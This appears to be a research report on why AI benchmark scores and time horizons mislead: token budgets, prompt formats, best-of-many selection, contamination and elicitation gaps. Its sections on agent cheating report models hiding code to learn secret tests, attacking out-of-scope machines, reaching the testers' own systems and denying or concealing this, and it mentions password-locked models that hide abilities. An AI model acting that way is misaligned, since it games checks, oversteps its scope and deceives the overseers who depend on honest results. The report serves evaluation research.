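The first two rows have the same budget, so they differ because of the choice of models and dates. Two strong models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, appeared after the February estimate. Only the difference between the second and third rows shows the effect of the budget. Comparing 4.7 months with 40 to 50 days would overstate the speed-up due to the budget by about a factor of two.

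The larger token budget made the trend steeper because newer models gained more from it. If it had multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, the trend line would have moved up but kept its slope. At the current frontier, the larger budget raises the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Trends that differ by 60% take roughly a year to produce a sevenfold gap, so the best models of a year earlier must have gained little from the extra tokens. This agrees with what AISI and Irregular found about models before November 2025.

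A fixed budget also affects long tasks more than short ones. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI looked for the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens, and found that the tokens needed rise with the time a person would take. It estimates that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These round figures imply a steeper rise than the power-law exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 that AISI also reports, so they are only a rough guide. As models improve, more of the tasks they could solve need more tokens than a fixed budget allows.

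The choice of token budget can greatly change a forecast of when the best models will reach a cyber horizon of 40 hours, a person's working week. With the smaller budget, the horizon starts at 2 hours and doubles every 67 to 91 days, so the models need about 10 to 13 months. With the larger budget, it starts at 14 hours and doubles every 40 to 50 days, so they need two to two and a half months. The smaller budget understates both the current level and the rate of growth, and both errors make the forecast date too late.

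The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes independent work by Lyptus Research that supports the finding that a larger token budget raises scores. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

Some tests go further and allow no written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5 has a 50% horizon of about 3 minutes under this condition, and that the horizon of frontier models doubles every 373 days. Both estimates are very uncertain. The doubling time ranges from 167 to 691 days, and the full paper, *Think Fast* (2026), gives a range of 0.8 to 62 minutes for GPT-5.5's horizon.

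#### How far to trust the steeper trend

The token budget's effect on the level of the horizons is better established than the exact doubling times. In its earlier analysis, AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon comes from extending the fitted curve unless AISI has since added longer tasks. AISI also wrote there that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. It has since fitted a penalised curve similar to METR's, a kind of fit that METR found could distort horizons.

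The best models' results on the longest tasks also don't fit the explanation neatly. Within 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The small budget can't have lowered their scores on those tasks, so some of the gain from a larger budget must come from shorter tasks.

### Where extra tokens add little or do harm

Newer models make better use of extra tokens on only some kinds of tasks. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's score rises with more tokens once it starts to solve tasks. The rise was clearly steeper for newer models on capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but release date made little or no difference on HLE, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. A fixed budget should therefore distort the measured rate of progress most in security, mathematics and command-line tasks, where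 agents can run code to check their work.

Extra tokens may not help on tasks that depend on knowledge a model either has or lacks, possibly including HealthBench. Even where extra tokens help, MIRI found that scores stopped improving past some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. In its March post, AISI noted that METR's results suggest the gains from very large budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

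Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema and colleagues, 2025) as evidence of this, and they limited the models to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call because HLE accuracy reportedly peaks at that length. A curve based on each attempt's best answer hides this loss, so it overstates how much a large budget helps someone who has to use the model's last answer.

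The agent that uses more tokens isn't always the better one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested security agents on attack and defence. On Cybench, a set of attack tasks, success rose with the token budget. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate security incidents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. A better model can therefore outweigh a larger token budget, though Opus might still have scored higher with more tokens.

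AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. It has not yet published the detailed analysis, so it is unclear how many of these reversals are due to chance in a small number of attempts. A time horizon averages over many tasks, so forecasters can't use a rising one to predict whether the next model will do better on a particular task.

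## How release scores can overstate what a model can do

Some release scores are too high, meaning that the model would not reach them on new questions of the same kind, with the same settings and without breaking the rules of the task. This can happen because the developer chose a favourable prompt format or published the best of many runs, because test questions leaked into the training data, or because an agent cheated. Better prompts, more samples and larger token budgets tend to raise a model's score after its release, so a forecaster who knew only about these methods would assume that every release score is too low.

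### Prompt format

The scores of early models could depend heavily on details unrelated to the question. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four short film reviews labelled positive or negative, then asked it to label new ones. Changing only the order of the four examples moved accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than chance, to 93.4%.

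GPT-3 leaned towards certain answers whatever the review said. It favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and words that are common in its training text. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. To measure this bias, the researchers replaced the review with "N/A". After one example of each label, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%, whereas an unbiased model would give it 50%.

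They then divided each label's probability by the probability that the same label got for "N/A". If a new review gets 60% for positive and 40% for negative, the corrected scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to negative. Across their tasks, this correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. Many of the low scores therefore understated what the model knew. The 93.4% was a real result, but a user whose examples were in another order would not get it.

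Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the prompt's formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and option numbering. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap between the best and worst scores. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate these gaps.

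A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so the choice of format could reverse a ranking. In a comparison of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, when one led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time.

#### Newer models

Some models released since then are barely sensitive to prompt format, while others are extremely sensitive. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested four models from 2024 on seven question-answering benchmarks. He put the same questions into five wrappers, which are templates that tell the model how to lay out its answer. One wrapper asked for a plain answer, and another asked for JSON, a strict data format. The table shows the average gap between the best and worst wrapper, first in accuracy and then in the share of answers that the grading program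 could read.

| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 points | 74.3 points |
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points |

Most of the variation came from answers that the program could not read. When the wrapper asked for JSON, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its answers with formatting marks that the instructions prohibited, and its accuracy was 0.7%. That score is almost useless as a measure of what Phi-4 knows. Mehta also limited every answer to 24 tokens, which is too few for the wrapper that asked for reasoning first. The study therefore shows how badly a careless test can underrate a model, but it gives little evidence that a carefully chosen format makes a model look better than it is.

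A prompt's wording can greatly change a model's score on single questions while hardly changing its average. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". One wording scored 61 points higher on one question, and the other scored 63 points higher on another. Over the whole benchmark, these differences cancelled out, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

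Readers also overrate a model when they take its benchmark score as the share of questions it answers reliably. In the same study, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly in at least 51 of 100 runs, but only 36.1% in at least 90 runs and 30.1% in all 100. Meincke and colleagues add that 30.1% is not significantly better than the 25% a guesser would get. That comparison is unfair to GPT-4o, because a guesser would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row.

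Strong reasoning models are the least sensitive to prompt changes. In Ku's tests on the law school admission exam, neither rewording the prompt nor shuffling the answer options significantly changed the score of any of the eight models. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the original answer order and 98.7% with the new one. Two small models that scored around 60% switched between right and wrong on 25% to 30% of the questions after the shuffle, but about equally often in each direction, so their totals stayed about the same.

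Scores close to 100% leave little room for any effect, so these results may not carry over to harder tests. In agent tests, the harness plays a role similar to that of the prompt format, and in Starace's GAIA tests it still changed the scores of most recent models considerably. For multiple-choice questions, though, format is now a minor source of error in leading models' scores.

### The best of many runs

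A developer who tries several prompts and publishes the best result is publishing a score that is partly luck. Suppose the developer writes 20 equally good prompts for a benchmark of 200 questions, and with each prompt the model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly. Each prompt's expected score is 140 out of 200, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The best of 20 independent results is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The developer therefore publishes about 76%, or 152 correct answers, for a model that would score 70% on new questions with any of the prompts.

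In general, the expected inflation is approximately

inflation ≈ *e_k* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the true accuracy, *n* is the number of questions, and *e_k* is the average maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. The correlation *ρ* measures how closely the scores of different prompts rise and fall together. The table assumes a true accuracy of 70% and no correlation.

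| Prompts tried | *e_k* | Inflation with 200 questions | Inflation with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.9 points | 3.6 points |

In practice the correlation is above zero, because all the prompts are tested on the same questions and an easy question is easy in most formats. With a correlation of 0.5, the inflation for 20 prompts and 200 questions falls from 6 points to about 4.

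The same arithmetic applies to the study by Sclar and colleagues. With 1,000 questions per task, the best and worst of ten equally good formats could differ by 4 or 5 points by chance alone. That might explain much of a typical 7.5-point gap, but not a 76-point one. Chance also matters when the difference between models is small. Microsoft passed Gemini Ultra on MMLU by 0.06 points with the third version of its method. If the three versions had been equally good, choosing the best would have added up to 0.2 points by luck, even with MMLU's roughly 15,000 questions.

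Some prompts are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is usually real, and finding a better prompt is ordinary elicitation. The developer can separate the real gain from luck by choosing among the 20 prompts on one set of questions and reporting the winner's score on another. On average, the luck disappears and the real gain remains. Nori and colleagues did this by setting aside a fifth of each medical dataset before designing Medprompt. Repeating the experiment also helps. When Guo and colleagues did so, most of their gains over the original power sampling were not statistically significant.

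#### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Arena score comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength *s* such that

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*s_B* − *s_A*) / 400))

A lead of 50 points therefore means that A wins about 57% of the votes between the two.

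In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the organisers let a few large companies test many models privately and then choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. No academic laboratory tested a model privately in that period.

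The researchers measured the effect on the live site. Several of them work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unsurprising. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which did well in internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them.

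The size of the advantage is less certain than its existence. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the expected best score rose with the number of variants. But they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which can't both be true of the same simulation. A simpler estimate uses the margins of error. If these are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of a score is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points above its true strength. That corresponds to winning 53% of votes against an equally strong model with a single entry.

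Meta's variants presumably differed, so its best score would also reflect a better model. But users benefit only if the company releases the variant that scored best, and the researchers note that nothing guaranteed this. They recommend that the organisers publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a stated number of variants, such as three at a time.

#### Choosing the prompts for a whole leaderboard

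Whoever chooses the prompts can also determine which model ranks first. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied embedding models, the kind of model that Medprompt uses to find similar questions. Many of these models accept a short instruction describing the task, and the developer can choose the instruction for a benchmark. The researchers tested six small models on 11 datasets, with about 40 reasonable instructions for each.

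Each of the six models could take first place when it had its best instructions and its rivals had their worst, including the model that came last with the default instructions. This requires one party to control every model's prompt, as the writer of a comparison might. A developer normally controls only its own model's prompt, which has a smaller effect. One model rose from fifth place to third when it had its best instructions and its rivals had their defaults.

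Most models' published scores were above the median score across reasonable instructions, as one would expect if developers tend to report the prompt that worked best. The researchers point out that this can happen without any intention to mislead. But some published scores were far below the scores from most other instructions. The study covers only models with up to 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the choice of instruction.

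Readers usually can't tell how much of a model's lead is luck. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Leaked questions and narrow fit

Developers train models on text from the web, which contains many benchmark questions with their answers. When these questions end up in the training data, which is called contamination, a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers try to prevent this by removing text that shares long strings of words with a benchmark, but this filter can miss paraphrases.

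A direct test is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a new benchmark, GSM1k, with 1,205 problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from any language model. The researchers matched it to GSM8K in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, and kept it private.

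A fall in scores is evidence of contamination only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so they checked this in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and paid them for finding the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- People who had 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated the publication of GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

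The new problems are therefore about as hard as the old ones, and possibly a little easier, yet some models scored up to 8 points lower on them. On tests of this size, the difference between two scores near 80% has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points from chance alone, so an 8-point drop is unlikely to be luck, but a 2-point drop for a single model could be. The stronger evidence is that nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's test questions also tended to drop more, which suggests that some of them had seen the questions in training.

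The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored about the same on both sets, and some of Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better on the new one. The researchers considered two explanations. Developers of leading models may filter their data more carefully, or a strong enough model may solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. They favour the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop on the new set, and Mistral seems unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

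Even the affected models could do much of what their scores implied. Contamination inflated Phi-2's score but did not account for most of it. The model scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model with more than 25 times as many parameters.

Ulurmak and Kurban are more cautious about the GSM1k result, which they think raises a concern about exposure in the models tested but does not separate contamination from every other cause of a score gap. For example, a model might have trained on many problems in GSM8K's style without seeing any of the test questions. They also warn that failing to detect contamination does not show that the training data were clean. Searching the training data requires access that outsiders rarely have. Checking whether a model assigns suspiciously high probability to the test questions requires its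 token probabilities. Comparing scores on old and new questions requires neither, but it depends on the two sets being equally hard.

Another approach is to keep each problem but change its numbers. Zhang, Da and colleagues describe work by Srivastava and colleagues (2024), who wrote benchmark problems as functions that generate new values for each test. The 2024 results suggest that contamination substantially inflated scores on MATH, including those of leading models. The reassuring result for leading models on GSM8K may therefore not hold for harder mathematics, where memory can help more. However, new numbers test only a small part of the skill, because the structure of the problem stays the same.

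Ku ran a similar small check on reasoning models. He compared their scores on an official law school admission test from April 2025, which appeared after the training data of all eight models ended, with their scores on ten older tests that may have been in that data. For each of the six strongest models, the scores on the new test and the older ones differed by less than 3 points. The new test has only 77 questions, so each is worth 1.3 points and a small effect would be hard to see.

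#### Training towards the test

A model can also fit a benchmark too closely without having seen its questions. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data while changing how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. The model trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test set with the same kind of prompts, while the model trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The extra Arena data brought only limited benefits on other tasks. The higher score shows skill at pleasing people who write Arena-style prompts, but it is a misleading measure of general ability.

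Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, according to the same study, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than a third. The researchers could not see whether the companies trained on these data. If the companies did, some of their lead on the leaderboard would come from training on its prompts.

Zhang, Da and colleagues saw a similar pattern among little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard for open models, many of which did much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. This matters most for forecasts about open or lesser-known models. Forecasters who track only the best score on a benchmark are mostly tracking leading models, which scored nearly the same on both tests.

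Errors in a benchmark can also lower scores. Some CodeContests tests, for example, rejected working programs. The same benchmark can therefore contain errors that raise scores and errors that lower them, and the published score doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Cheating in agent tests

An agent that can run commands and search files can also get a high score by passing the test without doing the task. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described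 the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness.

A tester has to decide how to count attempts in which the model cheats. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, solves it honestly in two, fails in three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 40% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if the tester counts them as successes. The time horizon depends on success rates like these, especially those on the longest tasks.

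| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's software time horizon puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time work for a person, which is 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. If software horizons doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for cyber horizons in February 2026, this gap would equal about 21 months of progress.

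Each way of counting successful cheats has its own bias. Counting them as successes overstates how well the model can do the tasks itself. Counting them as failures may understate this, because the model might have solved the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Discarding them is fair only if the model cheats equally often on the tasks it could solve and on those it couldn't. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the upper end of its confidence interval is more than five years of full-time work.

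METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It bases its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far beyond other leading models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR applied the usual rule to earlier models too, so 11.3 hours is the most comparable figure. But the rule has a larger effect on models that cheat more often, so a trend line through these figures partly reflects differences in how often the models cheat. METR adds that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can also change the rate of cheating.

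#### Cheating in security tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers the same problem in capture-the-flag tasks, where the model is supposed to hack, but only within a defined scope. AISI counts any action that is out of scope or against the rules as cheating, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. It used a second language model to review the full record of each attempt.

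Every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not generally cheat more often, so AISI thinks the rate depends substantially on how a developer trained the model, not only on its ability. The true rates could be higher than measured because the reviewing model may have missed some cases.

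In one test, AISI had set up the task wrongly, and it was impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage, and AISI has since tightened its security.

Asking a model whether it has cheated is unreliable. Models did not consistently admit to attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. They sometimes described a prohibited action as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Reading the chain of thought is not enough either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there. In some cases they considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

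An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it succeeds and the tester misses it. AISI says its staff review the records of all its published capability tests by hand and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its reported results. AISI's cyber time horizons depend on this review, so cheating that staff missed could still inflate them. The review also takes time, which AISI expects to become a problem if developers release models faster. Other testers may not check as carefully, so a forecaster who uses an agent score should find out whether anyone read the transcripts and how the testers counted attempts that broke the rules.

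## When a measured score is a lower bound

A correct answer shows that a model can answer the question, unless it was a lucky guess. A wrong answer shows only that the model failed with that prompt and those settings, and a different prompt or different settings might have worked. In July 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen, one of the first outside users of GPT-3, wrote that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that when GPT-3 failed, he could nearly always find a prompt and settings that worked. A MetaFilter discussion from that month, *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), preserves his post. Another early user wrote in *GPT-3*, a post about story prompts, that a failed task proves only that the prompt did not work.

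Early tests of GPT-3 could easily make it look less capable than it was. A comment in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum discussion, points out that if greedy decoding gets a prompt wrong, it will do so in every run, even if sampling several answers and ranking them would almost always produce the right one. The commenter says some widely shared examples of GPT-3's stupidity arose this way. Adding examples to the prompt could also lower performance. Reynolds and McDonell found that GPT-3 translated French better with a bare "French: / English:" format than with the ten-example prompt that Brown and colleagues used.

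The computer scientist Ernest Davis tested the limits of such repairs. One user had written a prompt that got GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions with "Yo be real". Davis added three examples and the option of saying "I don't know", then asked mostly sensible questions. GPT-3 sometimes replied "Yo be real" to sensible questions too, and answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. When he tried some of the same questions with the original prompt, it gave wrong answers instead of "I don't know".

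Davis's test shows a gap in the argument. Even if each question has some prompt that works, there may be no single prompt that works for all of them. Someone who doesn't know the answers can't choose a new prompt for each question, so people can use the ability only if one prompt works for all the questions.

### Capability at a given cost

The argument becomes precise once we fix what a model's capability is. Let *e* stand for an elicitation method, meaning a complete procedure that covers the prompt, the decoding, the tools, the harness and any light fine-tuning. Let *S*(*e*) be the model's expected score with that method, averaged over all tasks of the kind that the benchmark samples and over the randomness in the model's output. Each method has a cost, which can include computation and the time of the people who develop it. The capability at cost *c* is the highest expected score over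 all methods that cost at most *c*:

*C*(*c*) = max { *S*(*e*) : cost(*e*) ≤ *c* }

*C*(*c*) never falls as *c* grows, because a larger budget only adds methods to choose from. The maximum also includes methods that nobody has invented yet. When Wei and colleagues published chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM's capability on word problems stayed the same, but people learned of a method that scored closer to it. The elicitation gap of a method *e* is *C*(*c*) − *S*(*e*).

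Suppose a tester uses a method *e*₀ that costs at most *c*. It is one of the methods in the set, so *S*(*e*₀) can't be higher than the maximum. The tester runs it on a sample of test questions and gets the score *X*. If the questions are a random sample of the tasks, and the tester fixed the method beforehand, the expected value of *X* is *S*(*e*₀). Therefore

E[*X*] = *S*(*e*₀) ≤ *C*(*c*)

Any single honest method thus gives a lower bound in expectation. "Honest" covers several conditions:

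- **The test questions are clean.** Leaked questions can raise the expected value of *X* above *S*(*e*₀).
- **The tester chose the prompt and settings on other data.** If 20 prompts are about equally good and close to the best that cost *c* allows, the highest of their observed scores can be expected to exceed *C*(*c*), even though no single prompt's true score does.
- **Nobody cheats.** The model must do the task within its rules, and the method must not supply the skill that the test measures.
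- **The cost is complete.** Ten thousand samples per question count only together with a way of choosing among them that doesn't use the official answer.

*STaD* (2026), for example, supplies part of the skill by giving models the results of intermediate steps. Scores rose on all three of the paper's benchmarks, including GSM8K. According to the paper, the gains show which intermediate skill a model lacked, not that its capability improved.

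Even when all four conditions hold, a tester has to allow for sampling error, because one observed score can exceed *C*(*c*) by luck. The usual allowance is to subtract 1.645 standard errors, which gives a figure that the true score exceeds with about 95% confidence:

lower limit ≈ *X* − 1.645 × √(*X*(1 − *X*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of questions. A score of 60% on 500 questions supports the claim that the model's capability is at least 56%. A score of 50% on 12 questions, the number of FrontierMath problems that McFadyen and colleagues used, supports a claim of only about 25%. (With so few questions the formula is inaccurate, so that figure comes from the exact binomial calculation.)

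The lower bound doesn't show how far above it the capability lies. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes the problem geometrically. Observed performance forms an inner region, which grows as elicitation improves, and theory may supply an outer region that the model can't leave. The distance between the two remains unknown. In practice, testers rarely have anything like an outer region.

### How much a failure tells

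Taken literally, Branwen's sentence would make failures worthless, and they are not. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a model has some ability. Suppose also that, if it does, each method she tries has a 30% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. After *n* failed methods, the probability that the ability exists is

*P* = 0.7^*n* / (0.7^*n* + 1)

This gives a probability of 41% after one failure, 14% after five and 3% after ten. It never reaches zero, but a thorough search can make it small.

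Ten failed methods are strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the methods differ in the ways that matter, and nobody knows in advance which ways those are. Hendrycks and colleagues allowed GPT-3 at most 20 tokens for each MATH answer. They would have learned hardly more from a hundred rewordings of their prompt under that limit than from one, because no version left room for written steps. A tester in 2021 could not have included chain-of-thought prompting among the methods to test without already suspecting that it worked.

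### Three things a score may stand for

People who quote a benchmark score may mean any of three quantities. These can differ widely, as Kojima and colleagues' GSM8K results for one version of GPT-3 show.

| Quantity | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) on GSM8K | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| What this set-up scores | 15.6%, with eight examples without steps | Someone comparing models under equal conditions |
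| What the weights could reach | At least 48.7%, with eight examples with steps | A safety tester |
| What an ordinary user gets | About 10.4%, with the question only | Someone deciding whether to use the model |

The 15.6% score comes from the standard way of testing models at the time, and a score published at release would have been similar. It is at least 33 points below what the weights could reach, so a safety tester relying on it would underestimate the model. It is also 5 points above what a user got by simply typing in the question, so a customer relying on it would expect too much.

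A release score is higher than what users get whenever the developer's testing method costs more than users will pay. Google's headline MMLU score for Gemini Ultra used 32 chains of thought per question, and the model scored about six points lower when it gave one direct answer. Reasoning models have narrowed this difference on word problems because they write out their steps without being prompted. With agents, a user with a good commercial harness may even get better results than a tester with a plain one.

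NAAIMES advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure before they choose a test. If they want to predict how a model will perform in a customer-service product, the prompts and interaction style should resemble that product's. If they want to measure the model's best performance, they may revise the prompt over several runs, for example to reduce refusals, and should record each change and its effect. According to the guidance, elicitation still matters when measuring typical use, because testers have to make sure the results reflect how the model would perform in practice.

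Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score a model will achieve on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. A benchmark run gives only a lower bound on capability, so safety testers have to estimate the elicitation gap and add it to the measured score to get an upper bound.

### How evaluators estimate the gap

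The most direct method is to improve the elicitation step by step and see how much the score rises. METR (2024) did this with GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as building a small web server, fixing a faulty system and answering questions that require browsing. METR had not used these tasks in its own development work. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point the agents had stopped improving.

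GPT-4's base model, in a simple agent that could run Bash and Python, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded on 30% in the same agent. METR then improved the agent by rewriting the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and having the model propose eight actions at every step, from which a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one. The success rate rose to 38%. With margins of about 6 points on each figure, the last gain was not statistically significant.

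OpenAI's training brought most of the gain, about as much as METR's best agent improved when it switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model much more capable as an agent once its developer has competently trained it to act as one. Two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent with the same model, which suggests that a tester can easily and accidentally underestimate a model's capability by a large margin.

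METR noted that it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% is probably too low and the first gain too large. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, it left many obvious techniques untried, and it expected that substantial further improvement was possible. The tasks also did not focus on dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have done less to optimise.

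#### Counting fixable failures

It would take too long to try every improvement on every new model. METR (2024) therefore proposed a way to estimate what moderate effort could achieve without making all of it. Evaluators first give the model basic fine-tuning and the best tools they have. They improve the agent on a development set of tasks, then run it on a separate test set and sort the remaining failures into three kinds:

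- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. For instance, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off the instructions.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks makes more mistakes. Davis's prompt for nonsense questions would belong here.

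Evaluators correct all spurious failures, either by fixing the cause and rerunning the task or by counting the attempt as a success. They do not correct real failures. They may treat tradeoffs like spurious failures, or try to fix them on the development set and accept those that remain. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed, 15 fail for spurious reasons and 45 fail for real ones. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises its score from 40% to 55%.

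The adjusted score is no longer strictly a lower bound. If evaluators count 15 failures as successes, they are predicting that the fixes would work, and they may be wrong. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested whether the three kinds behave as it expected. It proposed comparing scores on the development and test sets, since a much higher development score suggests overfitting. It also proposed running the whole procedure on a model that evaluators already know well, and possibly on a password-locked model. Evaluators know what they ought to find in a password-locked model because its makers have trained it to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

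At the end, the evaluators say that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Another team can test that claim later by trying to improve it. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month, but evaluators often get less time. In 2024 METR had about ten days with OpenAI's first o1 models and could not set a confident upper bound on their abilities. Small changes to the agent had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

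#### Shared practice and uneven effort

The UK's AI Security Institute has standardised how its teams run elicitation experiments. Its checklist requires a proper baseline and a pilot study, and covers leaked data and differences between development and test tasks. Teams report failed methods as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. They also consider who might use the model, because attackers' skill and computing budgets affect how much of its capability they could reach. The institute's post cites research that finds elicitation gains equivalent to increasing training compute by 5 to 20 times, but reports no gap of its own. It also suggests that strong elicitation may be a cheap way to preview what later models will do with little elicitation.

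Scores can be compared over time only if the gap between measured and actual capability is about the same for every model, and often it isn't. According to Starace, METR's paper on time horizons treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds because better elicitation can make a very large difference. METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and did less for the rest. A trend line through such scores partly reflects differences in tuning effort.

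### What academic papers test

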